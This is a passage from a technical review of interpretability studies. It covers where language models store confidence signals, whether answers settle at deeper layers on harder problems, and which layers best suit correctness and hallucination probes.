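| Steering | 21–25 | 0.35–0.42 | 30–35 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Patching | 25 | 0.42 | after 30 | above 0.50 |
| Mean ablation | 25 | 0.42 | after 30 | above 0.50 |
| Swapping | 26 | 0.44 | later than at the newline | – |
| Blocking attention from this token | 22–28 | 0.37–0.47 | 30–36 | 0.50–0.60 |

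In the original prompt, blocking the colon's attention to the newline had no effect. More than a hundred tokens of instructions lie between the two, and these can probably pass the information on. Blocking every later token's attention to the newline changed 20% of ratings.

Kumaran and colleagues say these experiments rule out on-demand computation, but they tested this most directly at the colon. Blocking all later tokens from attending to the answer changed 70% of ratings, and blocking all of them except the newline still changed 40%. Tokens in the instructions may therefore also draw on the answer directly, and some of the assessment could happen there, after the request. The researchers describe stored confidence as the dominant route rather than the only one.

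### The layer depends on the token

The layer at which Gemma forms its stated confidence therefore depends on which token is examined. Interventions at the newline work best about 40% of the way through the network, while those at the colon work best beyond the midpoint. A study that probes only the last token of the prompt would place the signal later than one that probes the newline, even in the same run.

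The range is even wider when Gemma checks its own answers. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma its earlier answer and asked whether it was correct. They corrupted the answer's tokens, which left Gemma almost unable to tell right answers from wrong ones, and then restored one vector at a time.

| Restored position | Best layer | Relative depth | Error detection recovered |
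|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the answer | 15 | 0.26 | about 100% |
| Newline after the answer | 30 | 0.50 | about 74% |
| Last token of the prompt | 35 | 0.58 | about 107% |

Ablating the newline alone had no effect on error detection at any layer. Ablating it together with the last answer token impaired error detection more around layer 27 than ablating the answer token alone, so the two positions seem to hold overlapping copies of the signal. The newline is a convenient place to read the signal because it isn't part of the answer, but error detection doesn't always depend on it.

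How well Gemma's stated confidence can be predicted from its activations also depends on what it has processed so far. At the last token before a short answer, a linear readout of the confidence it later stated had an R² of about 0.2, compared with about 0.75 at the newline. Steering, patching and ablation at that earlier token had no effect. In the multiple-choice experiments on abstention, Kumaran and colleagues found a stronger signal just before the answer, with an R² of 0.39 at layer 37 (relative depth 0.61). The signal was close to zero at the end of the question, before the options. Once the model has read the options, it can apparently start assessing them before it chooses one.

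### What the stored signal contains

The newline might simply store how probable the answer's tokens were. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues predicted the stated confidence from six summaries of those probabilities, including their average and their minimum, and then added the newline's vector:

R²(added by the vector) = R²(vector and token probabilities) − R²(token probabilities)

The six summaries together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Adding the vector explained up to 38 percentage points more, with the peak around layer 40 (relative depth 0.66). The signal is therefore most readable well after layers 21 to 26, where changing it has the most effect. Confidence was also readable at the token after the newline, where interventions had no effect.

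The researchers conclude that Gemma makes a richer assessment of how well the answer fits the question. But its stated confidence predicted correctness slightly less well than the average token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

The additional information may be about what the model will do with its answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked models to rate their confidence and later had them decide whether to give their answer to a user or say "I don't know". Across eight models, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC.

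The gap is larger in the internal vectors. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe just after the answer predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 at layer 38 whether the model would later abstain. A probe for correctness levelled off at about 0.66 from layer 30. Both probes used the vector from before the model was given the option to abstain. In Gemma 3 27B, the decision was most readable at layer 32 (0.53).

A noisy estimate of correctness could produce some of this pattern. If a model abstains whenever its estimate falls below a threshold, the estimate will predict abstention better than it predicts correctness. To account for this, Kumaran took four models answering without reasoning and removed the part of their stated confidence that calibrated answer probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness only at chance level (0.49). This argument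 assumes that the answer probabilities capture most of the model's information about whether its answer is correct.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that stated confidence is readable in the later layers of the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B with an R² of 0.85, along a direction nearly at right angles to the one for accuracy. A monitor trained on stated confidence could therefore predict it well and still miss many of the model's errors.

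In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that push a model's confidence ratings too high. They took wrong answers by small models, substituted other answers, and traced which components changed the model's preference for high numbers over low ones. In Qwen2.5-3B, most of these were feed-forward networks in layers 24 to 35 of 36 (relative depth 0.69 to 1.00), acting at the last token of the prompt. Replacing the model's answer lowered its confidence by similar amounts whether the new answer was right or wrong, so these components respond to what the model answered, largely regardless of whether it is true.

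That finding applies to errors where substituting the right answer sharply lowered confidence. For errors where it raised confidence, the ten most important components were entirely different, so other parts of the model may respond to whether an answer is correct. Zhao and colleagues measured effects only at the last token, so their results don't show whether the model had already stored an assessment at the newline.

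### Other models and datasets

Kumaran and colleagues repeated the steering, patching, ablation and swap experiments in Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 28 layers. The newline again had an effect, at earlier layers than the colon, though steering was weaker than in Gemma. Qwen rarely used the extreme ratings, so they had to contrast "Likely" with "Unlikely", which may have produced a weaker steering direction.

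In Magistral Small, a 40-layer model that writes out its reasoning before answering, patching and swapping at the newline changed the confidence ratings, but ablating the newline did not. The model's stated confidence became more readable as the reasoning went on, and was about as readable at the last reasoning token as at the newline. The colon can therefore probably get the information from the reasoning when the newline's copy is missing. Magistral rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain", which left few low-confidence cases to study.

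None of these experiments varied the wording within a prompt format, for example by telling the model to sound uncertain. The main results come from short answers without written reasoning, where the newline comes after almost all the relevant text. In a long answer with several claims, confidence in each claim might be stored at a different token.

The researchers ran the patching, ablation and swap experiments on two more datasets with Gemma. BigMath was much the hardest of the three for Gemma, which got 40.2% of its questions right, compared with 76.8% on MMLU and 77.4% on TriviaQA. The newline mattered on all three datasets, but the token after it did not. On MMLU, where most ratings were high, swaps worked mainly to raise confidence. The researchers did not test whether the layer with the strongest effect differed between datasets, or sort the questions within a dataset by difficulty,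 so they could have missed a shift of a few layers on harder questions.

Zhao and colleagues compared components across datasets and found that, in Qwen2.5-3B, eight of the ten most important components on PopQA were also in the top ten on both MMLU and NQOpen, a set of questions from web searches. The layers that inflate the model's confidence ratings therefore stayed largely the same when the subject and format of the questions changed.

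## Whether answers settle at later layers when problems are harder

Researchers have tested more directly how difficulty affects answer commitment, the layer at which a model's top answer stops changing. Some find that answers to harder inputs settle at later layers, while others find the same depth on every task. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what they measured.

### Prediction depth in image classifiers

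Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, introduced prediction depth for networks that classify images. At each layer, a nearest-neighbour classifier finds the 30 training images whose vectors are closest to the new image's vector and predicts their most common label. The prediction depth is the earliest layer at which this classifier and those at all later layers agree with the network's final answer.

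Suppose the classifiers at layers 0 to 5 return "cat", "dog", "cat", "dog", "dog", "dog", and the network's final output is "dog". The prediction depth is 3, even though "dog" first appears at layer 1. The definition doesn't use the true label, so a wrong answer has a prediction depth too.

Average prediction depth was lowest for pictures of clothing, followed by house numbers, photographs in 10 classes, and photographs in 100 classes. Most people would probably rank the difficulty of the four datasets in the same order. Within a dataset, the images that settled only at the last layer tended to be confusing or mislabelled.

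Baldock and colleagues also trained 250 networks on random subsets of the same data. Nearly all the networks gave the same answer to an image with a low prediction depth, while the answer to an image with a high depth often changed with the training subset and the random starting weights. Early answers were also more accurate on average, but they are better evidence that an answer is stable across networks than that it is right, because some images received the same wrong answer early in almost every network.

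Prediction depth also depends on how the network was trained. Images whose predictions settled early had a larger gap between the network's top two scores. When Baldock and colleagues changed the training to shrink this gap, predictions settled only in the last hidden layers.

### Prediction depth in a language model

Belrose and colleagues adapted the measure to language models by replacing the nearest-neighbour classifiers with the tuned lens. They compared each question's prediction depth with how late in training the model learned it. Pythia 12B has 143 copies saved at different points in training. The researchers recorded when the model's answer to each multiple-choice question stopped changing from one copy to the next, then measured prediction depth in the final model.

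Answers to questions that the model learned later in training also tended to settle at later layers. With the tuned lens, the rank correlation was positive on all 11 tasks reported, from 0.16 to 0.66. With the logit lens, it was weaker on 8 of the 11 and negative on two. On QQP, where the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens, using the same model and questions.

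How late in training a model learns a question is a different measure from human difficulty, failure rate or number of steps. A question counts as learned once the model's answer is stable, even if the answer is wrong. On LogiQA, a set of four-option logic questions, Pythia 12B got only 21% right, below the 25% expected from guessing, yet the correlation was 0.50. A lasting preference for one option could produce this correlation, because the model would choose that option from early in training and from an early layer.

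### Frequent words and forced continuations

Single words within ordinary text also settle at different depths. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to four models, including Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers. For each word a model finally predicted, they recorded the earliest layer at which the lens ranked that word first. Determiners such as "the" were ranked first from around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives from around layer 20.

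Word frequency probably explains much of this gap. After the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the lens's top tokens were among the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia, compared with only about a third of the model's final predictions. About 80% of these early top tokens had changed by the last layer. So on most texts the lens's early top token is something like "the", and when the model's final prediction is also "the", the two match from the start. This kind of early match doesn't require any processing specific to the text.

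Gupta and colleagues tested whether the early guesses of frequent words came from the lens's training. They trained new lenses in which the most frequent token had a thousandth of its usual influence, and that token still dominated the early layers. They argue that this happens because a model without enough context does best by guessing common words. But frequent words would appear to settle early whether the guesses came from the model or the lens.

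Frequency is less likely to explain their results on facts. When the answer had three tokens, as in "New York City", the first token reached the top of Pythia 6.9B's ranking at around layer 27, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. Few words can follow "New York" in an answer, so the later tokens are easier to predict. However, the third token may settle early because the model already worked out the whole name while producing the first token, and attention lets later positions reuse that work.

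Among facts that the model recalled correctly, one-token answers settled earlier (around layer 15 in Pythia and 20 in Llama) than the first token of longer answers (around layer 25 in both). Gupta and colleagues suggest that starting a longer answer requires the model to anticipate the rest. Names that take several tokens tend to be rarer, which could also make them settle later.

### Finding the options before choosing one

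Answering a multiple-choice question takes two steps: identifying the allowed answers and selecting the best one. Gupta and colleagues found that these steps happen at different depths. On MMLU, the letters A to D rose to the top of the lens's ranking within the first half of the network, and the leading letter kept changing in the second half.

They confirmed the two stages without a lens. They saved Pythia's vector while it judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, then inserted it at the same layer while the model answered an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter when the vector was inserted in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was inserted in a later one. This showed that by the later layer, the vector determined the kind of answer the model would give.

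The format of a question may mainly determine the layer at which the answer options appear, while its difficulty may affect only the choice between them. A measurement that detects when the options appear could therefore give the same layer for easy and hard questions, even if the model needs more layers to choose on the hard ones.

### Harder tables settle later

Some of the clearest evidence that answers settle at later layers on harder problems comes from TabPFN-3, a transformer that processes tables, not language. It reads labelled rows, such as patients with a known diagnosis, and predicts the labels of new rows. In *When Does Depth Help?*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied the model's output decoder after each of its 24 main layers and measured prediction depth for 105,801 rows from 272 datasets.

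They defined a dataset's difficulty by the model's own failure rate, adjusted for guessing. With C classes:

difficulty = 1 − (accuracy − 1/C) / (1 − 1/C)

Difficulty runs from 0 for a perfect score to 1 for guessing, so 80% accuracy with two classes gives a difficulty of 0.4. On average, predictions settled at later layers for harder datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.69. In the easiest third of the datasets, 86% of predictions had reached their final answer by layer 9 (counting from 0) and had changed at most once on the way, compared with 54% in the hardest third.

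Part of this correlation comes from unbalanced classes. If 90% of rows have the same label, a model that predicts that label at every layer settles immediately and is right 90% of the time. Frequent words cause the same problem, but here the researchers could measure it. When they defined difficulty by how much the model improved on always guessing the most common label, the correlation fell to 0.36, which is still clearly positive.

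The pattern also appears within datasets. For each row, Gong and colleagues divided the distance to the nearest row with a different label by the distance to the nearest row with the same label. A ratio below 1 means the closest neighbour has a different label, so the row is ambiguous. The median ratio was 1.52 for predictions that settled early and 0.81 for those that kept switching between classes.

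Stopping TabPFN-3 at layer 13 reduced accuracy more on datasets where its answers settled late, so the later layers were improving its predictions there. Some of the apparent delay arises because the decoder fits the last layer best. But when the researchers trained a separate classifier for each layer, accuracy still rose from 82.2% at layer 2 to 85.6% at the last layer. TabPFN-3 has only 53 million parameters and was trained for one kind of task, so a language model may behave differently.

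### Measures of effective depth

Two of the studies that found no effect of difficulty measured effective depth, which is how many layers contribute materially to an output. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They skipped one layer at a time over the first part of a text and measured how much this changed what other layers wrote at later tokens. With e(ℓ) for the average effect of skipping layer ℓ:

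depth score = Σ ℓ · e(ℓ) / Σ e(ℓ)

In a three-layer model with effects of 5, 3 and 2, the score is 1.7. If the effects were 2, 3 and 5, it would be 2.3. A model that relied more on its later layers for hard problems would therefore have a higher score on them.

The score did not rise with the difficulty level of problems from the MATH benchmark, or with the number of facts a model had to combine in MQuAKE, a set of questions such as where the author of a certain book was born. Each level had only 20 examples.

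In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, Csordás and colleagues erased one token's information at a given layer and checked whether the answer changed. All the numbers in an arithmetic problem affected the answer until about the middle of the network and had little effect after that. If the model solved one step per group of layers, the numbers needed for the last step should have kept affecting the answer until later layers than the numbers needed for the first.

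The depth score counts only effects on later tokens, so it could easily miss a delay in the answer itself. Csordás and colleagues found that layers in the second half of the network barely affect later tokens, though they affect the token being predicted about as much as earlier layers do. If a hard problem delayed an answer from layer 50 to layer 60, the score might hardly change. The result is stronger evidence that models don't use later layers to build intermediate results for reuse than it is that hard answers settle no later than easy ones.

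Transformers may be able to use more depth on harder steps. In small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on maths problems, later steps of a calculation used later layers. However, they examined only four problems, and fine-tuning a Llama model mostly did not have the same effect.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, compared 12 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and AIME24 comes from a difficult high-school maths competition. They marked the end of a model's effective depth in three ways:

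- **Reinforcement:** the layer where updates begin to strengthen what is already in the residual stream instead of erasing it.
- **Divergence:** the layer where the KL divergence between the logit lens's prediction and the final output falls below half its highest value.
- **Overlap:** the layer where the logit lens's top five tokens first overlap with the model's final top five by more than 30%.

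The table gives the average relative depth of each marker over the models.

| Marker | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Divergence | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Overlap | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Two markers are slightly deeper on AIME24 than on HellaSwag, and one is slightly shallower. The differences are at most 0.04 of the model's depth, or about one layer in a 28-layer model. Models trained to write long chains of thought did not use more depth either.

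The markers are also noisy. The divergence row leaves out a 1.5B model whose marker was at layer 20 on HellaSwag, layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on AIME24. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the two logit-lens markers are somewhat unstable. The benchmarks also differ in subject and format, so a shift caused by the kind of text could hide one caused by difficulty.

### A fixed layer for multiple-choice answers

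Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, measured when answers settle. They applied the logit lens to four models on four sets of 100 multiple-choice questions. At each layer, they ranked the four answer letters and recorded the rank of the one the model finally chose. The hard decision layer is the layer where the average rank improves most over the previous layer.

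Three of the sets gave the same layer in every model: CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), QASC (questions that require combining facts) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). The fourth, SuperGPQA, has graduate-level questions and was the hardest for every model. The last two columns show the average rank of the final choice at the hard decision layer. An average of 1 would mean that the final choice already ranked first on every question.

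| Model | Layer on three datasets | Relative depth | Layer on SuperGPQA | Average rank, CommonsenseQA | Average rank, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 0.56 | 23 | 1.52 | 1.97 |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 0.63 | 20 | 1.36 | 1.35 |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 0.69 | 25 | 1.01 | 1.09 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 0.80 | 33 | 1.73 | 1.90 |

In Qwen3-4B, almost every answer settled at layer 25. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose in one step from 26%, about chance, to 87%, and ended at 86%. Using three or five options instead of four, or numerals instead of letters, did not change the layer where answers settled in the two models tested.

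The ranks show a less abrupt change in Llama. At layer 18, Llama did not yet rank its final answer first on many questions. This was more common on MMLU-Pro, where its final accuracy was 59%, than on CommonsenseQA, where it was 80%. Llama's answers may therefore settle later on MMLU-Pro, even though the hard decision layer is the same for both sets. The corresponding difference in Granite is small enough to be chance.

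The hard decision layer is where an average over questions changes fastest, so it can stay the same even if the answers to the hardest questions settle well after it. It may also be the layer where the answer letters first become readable, which would depend more on the format than on the difficulty.

In the two exceptions, Llama and Granite on SuperGPQA, answers settled at later layers, as they would if difficulty mattered. But Llama's final accuracy there was only 32%, against 25% for guessing, and the layer where its answers settled returned to 18 after fine-tuning on similar questions. With 100 questions and accuracy so close to guessing, Llama's shift to layer 23 could be noise.

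### Family stories of two to ten steps

In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) designed a test that avoids several of these problems. They generated short family stories in which each sentence states one relationship. In a two-step story, Michael has a son named John, and John has a sister named Elizabeth. The story ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", and the next word should be "daughter". Longer stories chain up to ten relationships.

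The researchers define difficulty as the number of reasoning steps. Each of the 14 possible answers is a single token, so the model has to find the answer in one forward pass and the researchers can read every layer at the same position. They wrote 100 stories for each number of steps and tested models with 120 million to 14 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families.

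They chose the logit lens to measure how close each layer was to outputting the answer, rather than what a trained map could predict from that layer. At each layer, they recorded whether the top token was correct, whether the correct word ranked first among the 14 family words, and the total probability of those 14 words.

In every model, the logit lens began to assign high probability to family words about two-thirds of the way through the network. The depth varied between model families, with Phi-4 earliest and the Qwen2.5 models latest. For most of the smaller models, the curves for easy and hard stories began to rise at the same layer, but these models did poorly on all the stories.

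In Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning (14B), by contrast, both accuracy and the probability of family words began to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Curth and colleagues call this limited evidence that models adapt their use of depth to the task.

A second experiment traced how information moves from the story to the answer. The researchers changed one relationship, for example from "brother" to "uncle", so that the model's answer changed. They then restored the original vector at one token and one layer and measured how much this shifted the model back toward its original answer. In longer stories, information about the changed relationship spread to other tokens at earlier layers. On average, it also reached the last token earlier, though not in stories with a wider range of relationships. So models may handle longer chains partly by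 starting to combine information at earlier layers, which could not be detected by measuring only when the answer appears.

### Fine-tuning and late changes in confidence

The effect was clearer after training on the task. Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, either by updating all the weights or by using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. They applied LoRA only to the attention layers.

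Full fine-tuning and LoRA both taught the models to solve stories of up to ten steps. After full fine-tuning, accuracy rose at later layers for longer stories, especially in the larger models. After LoRA, it rose at about the same depth for every length. But restoring vectors showed that both kinds of model combined information over more layers for longer stories, starting earlier and finishing later.

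The fully fine-tuned models lost their general ability to write text and did worse on stories of 11 to 15 steps, which the LoRA models could still solve. Curth and colleagues suggest that a fully fine-tuned model already uses all its layers on the lengths it was trained on and has none left for longer ones. They also suggest that ordinary models can't use all their layers this way because they need some for general language processing.

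In the pretrained models, the entropy of the logit lens's prediction fell once family words appeared, indicating higher confidence. It rose again in the last layers, perhaps because those layers improve calibration. Curth and colleagues averaged these entropy curves over stories of all lengths, so the curves don't show whether confidence peaks later on longer, harder stories.

Phi-4-Reasoning was an extreme case. On ten-step stories, its accuracy reached 50% in the intermediate layers and fell to 10% at the output, where the top token was often a blank to fill in. The researchers attribute this partly to the prompt, which lacked the chat format the model was trained to expect.

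### Why the results disagree

Curth and colleagues think Hu and colleagues missed the effect partly because they averaged over many tokens. Most words in a worked solution are easy to predict, even when the problem is hard. If 10 of a solution's 200 tokens carry the difficult steps, and those 10 settle five layers later than they would in an easy problem, the average moves by a quarter of a layer. That is far less than the differences Gupta and colleagues found between kinds of word.

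The measures of difficulty also differ. A higher level on MATH doesn't necessarily mean that any single token needs more computation, because the model can write out more steps instead. The number of relationships in a family story corresponds more closely to the number of operations the model has to perform before its next token. But stories with more relationships are also longer, so the delay in the larger models could partly come from the longer prompt.

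Model size matters because a model that can't solve the long stories may not perform a longer computation on them. But size can't explain all the disagreement between studies, since Csordás and colleagues found no effect in a 70B model. This suggests that what they measured matters more than size.

Questions the model gets wrong can also create an apparent delay. If the model never finds the right answer, its accuracy on that question doesn't rise at any layer, which flattens the average curve for hard questions. In the invented example below, the questions the model answers correctly settle at the same layers in both groups.

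| | Layer 18 | Layer 20 | Layer 22 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of solved questions already right | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Accuracy, easy group (80% solved) | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Accuracy, hard group (40% solved) | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

If onset means the first layer with at least 30% accuracy, it is layer 20 for the easy group and layer 22 for the hard group. Dividing each group's accuracy curve by its final value removes the difference. Researchers can also compare only the questions the model solves, but the hard ones it solves may be the easier ones in their group, or lucky guesses.

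Prediction depth avoids this problem because it follows the model's final answer, right or wrong. However, when two answers are nearly tied, small updates can keep changing which one leads, making the prediction depth high even if the later layers contribute nothing useful. For the stories, the probability of family words is a further check because it can rise even when the model picks the wrong relative. It also rose earlier for short stories in the four larger models, so failed questions are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

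The best-controlled test in language models therefore provides evidence that answers settle several layers later on harder problems, but only in some models with at least 7 billion parameters. Most of the negative results don't rule out a delay of that size. The main exception is the result for Qwen3-4B, where nearly all multiple-choice answers settled at the same layer.

| Study | Measure of difficulty | Readout | Result |
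|---|---|---|---|
| Baldock and colleagues | Confusing or mislabelled images; harder image datasets | Nearest-neighbour classifiers | Harder images settle later |
| Belrose and colleagues | How late in training the answer becomes stable | Tuned lens | Later-learned questions settle later on all 11 tasks |
| Gupta and colleagues | Kind of word; position in a multi-token answer | Tuned lens | Function words and later answer tokens appear earlier |
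| Gong and colleagues | Model's failure rate on each dataset | TabPFN-3's own decoder | Harder datasets settle later |
| Csordás and colleagues | MATH level; number of facts to combine | Effect of skipping a layer on later tokens | No change |
| Hu and colleagues | Three benchmarks of increasing difficulty | Direction of updates; logit lens | Little or no change |
| Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal | Four multiple-choice datasets | Average rank of the final choice under the logit lens | Same layer, with two exceptions on the hardest set |
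| Curth and colleagues | Two to ten reasoning steps | Logit lens at a single token; restoring vectors | Easier stories rise earlier in some larger models and after full fine-tuning |

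## Whether the best layer for a correctness probe moves with the task

Even if harder problems delay answers by a few layers, the best layer for a correctness probe need not move with them, because an answer and the signs that it is right can become readable at different layers. For example, it might be readable by layer 12 that a medical question concerns an unfamiliar drug, which makes an error likely, but the model's choice of option C might be readable only at layer 25. The signal that best separates right choices from wrong ones might also appear after the choice, at layer 30. When the model writes out a solution, a probe at the end of the question predicts success before any answer exists.

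### Trivia, arithmetic and medical questions

Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, compared probing layers in Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters on TriviaQA, the GSM8K word problems and the MedQA medical exam questions. The probes predicted whether an answer was wrong from the model's state either just before the answer or at the answer's second-last token. The table gives the median best layer for each dataset across the three models, and for each model across the three datasets.

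| | Before the answer: relative depth | Layers from the end | After the answer: relative depth | Layers from the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.58 | 15 | 0.68 | 15 |
| GSM8K | 0.69 | 11 | 0.69 | 9 |
| MedQA | 0.83 | 9 | 0.89 | 3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (28 layers) | 0.68 | 9 | 0.68 | 9 |
| Qwen3 8B (36 layers) | 0.69 | 11 | 0.69 | 11 |
| Qwen3 32B (64 layers) | 0.83 | 11 | 0.89 | 7 |

Mrykhin and Malykh suggest counting layers from the end instead of using relative depth. Before the answer, the median best layer is 9 to 11 layers from the end in all three models, although its relative depth rises from 0.68 to 0.83. But the best layer still varies by dataset. After the answer, it is 15 layers from the end on TriviaQA and 3 on MedQA.

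The best layers are deeper for MedQA than for GSM8K. This order matches how hard the tasks are for most people, who find medical exams harder than grade-school arithmetic. It doesn't match the number of reasoning steps, since GSM8K problems take the most.

The datasets also differ in format. The prompts asked for a brief answer on TriviaQA, a step-by-step solution on GSM8K, and only the letter of an option on MedQA. A model's choice of letter tends to settle in the second half of the network, and a probe on earlier layers may be unable to predict whether that choice is correct. This could explain why the best layer on MedQA is late before the answer, but not why it is even later after the answer, when the letter is already in the text.

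Comparing best layers across these datasets may mean comparing different signals. In a separate test on Gemma 3 12B, Mrykhin and Malykh trained linear probes on two of the datasets and tested them on the third. The probes had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.57, close to chance, much like the factual probes that failed on word problems.

Each dataset's median also covers only three models, so it is just the middle value. On TriviaQA, the median relative depth moves from 0.58 before the answer to 0.68 after it. Only the 0.6B model has a layer at relative depth 0.68 (layer 19 of 28), and it has no layer at 0.58. The two medians therefore come from different models, so the difference between them doesn't measure a shift within either one.

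On MedQA, the linear probe for the 0.6B model had an AUROC of 0.514. A best layer chosen from scores this close to chance is mostly noise, yet it helps determine the median of the three values. The problem for the 32B model on GSM8K is that it probably made few mistakes for a probe to detect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in AUROC between two kinds of probe was 0.13 wide there, compared with 0.015 on TriviaQA.

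### How much the best layer varies between models

The best layer can vary more between models on one task than between these datasets. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trained correctness probes on the last token of nine models' written reasoning about problems from MATH-500, a sample of 500 competition math problems. The best layer ranged from 25% of the way through Phi-3.5-mini to 96% of the way through Qwen2.5-1.5B. That range of 71 percentage points is almost three times the gap between TriviaQA and MedQA for probes that read the model before it answers.

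Model size doesn't explain the range. In the Qwen2.5 family, the best probe depths were 96%, 75%, 57%, 81%, 50% and 80%, ordered from the smallest model to the largest. Each probe had only 100 training problems, so some of this variation is probably chance. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) also found a wide range for hallucination probes, from 9% in GPT-2 Small to 85% in Qwen2.5-7B. In one model, the probe worked best on the raw token vectors.

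Comparing tasks within one model avoids this problem. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) uses open models to read the text and gives the best layer for detecting hallucinations in answers to questions and in factual claims.

| Model | Question answering | Checking claims |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 71% | 83% |
| LLaMA-3-3B | 79% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86% | 50% |
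| LLaMA-3-8B | 81% | 56% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67% | 43% |

In four of the five models, the best layer for question answering is 22 to 36 percentage points deeper than for the other task. The paper's explanation is that in question answering, a source text competes with memorised facts until the deep layers. This is some evidence that the best layer depends on the kind of task, but little evidence about the effect of difficulty, because the two tasks differ in many other ways.

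### How much a nearby layer loses

Neighbouring layers can score almost the same, as the top eight did for Di Cicco's code probe. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), layer 18 was best for a Qwen model on one dataset, but layers 17 to 21 all scored above 0.93. Averaging the predictions of several good layers raised AUROC by at most 0.0086 over the best single layer.

A difference of 0.01 in AUROC between two layers means little without repeated runs, because retraining a probe can change its score by more than that. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, the standard deviation of AUROC over three random seeds was as high as 0.025.

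But these flat stretches cover only five to eight layers. In a 64-layer model, relative depths of 0.58 and 0.83 are 16 layers apart, and the loss across them could be larger. For example, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B in *The Confidence Manifold* lost 0.05 between the middle and the last layer. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) tested five depths from the first layer to the last. The best depth varied with the model and the task, but intermediate layers were consistently among the best. A middle layer may therefore be a reasonable choice for several tasks, even if it is not the best for any.

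### Earlier onset for recall than for reasoning

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) measured the onset layer instead of the best layer in five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They used factual questions from PopQA and SimpleQA, and reasoning problems from GSM8K and MATH.

Their probes predicted disagreement among a model's answers rather than correctness. For each question, they sampled ten answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and computed the entropy over the groups. Questions above the median entropy for that model and dataset counted as inconsistent. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times would count as consistent.

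The probes read the last token of the prompt at 21 depths. The onset was the first depth where the AUROC was at least 0.65 and remained so at the next depth. The average onset was 7% of the way through the network for factual questions and 28% for reasoning problems, a difference of 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10 to 33).

Ghosh and colleagues designed this test after seeing the results of a coarser one, which they had planned in advance. The coarser test had only five depths and gave weaker support for the difference. They had also predicted earlier onsets in larger models, but the results didn't support this.

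Among the reasoning problems, harder ones did not have later onsets. GSM8K, the easiest for people, had the latest. Four models had usable probes for both the easy levels (1 and 2) and the hard levels (4 and 5) of MATH. For easy problems, the onset came at 50% in the 1.5B model and 40% in the instruction-tuned 7B model. For hard problems, it came at 5% in both. In the 3B model, it came at 5% for both easy and hard problems. The fourth model also had an earlier onset for hard problems, but the researchers call that result noise because there were so few questions.

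A better explanation may be how much the question's wording reveals. Ghosh and colleagues also trained a classifier on only the words in each question. The table averages their results by question type.

| Questions | Average onset | Average AUROC from wording alone |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 6.8% | 0.81 |
| MATH, levels 4–5 | 7.5% | 0.71 |
| MATH, levels 1–2 | 29.0% | 0.66 |
| GSM8K | 47.5% | 0.55 |

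The onset is earlier when the wording alone predicts disagreement better. At the onset layer, the probe did not outperform the wording classifier in 9 of the 11 tests on factual questions. A probe at an early layer may therefore detect little more than the topic, whereas GSM8K problems are worded so similarly that a probe needs information the model computes in later layers.

The fixed threshold also tends to produce earlier onsets on tasks where probes score higher overall. On GSM8K, the probe for the 3B model never scored above 0.676, so it could only narrowly pass the 0.65 threshold. Each score came from about 100 questions. If half were consistent and half inconsistent, an AUROC near 0.7 would have a standard error of about 0.05, enough to move an onset by many layers.

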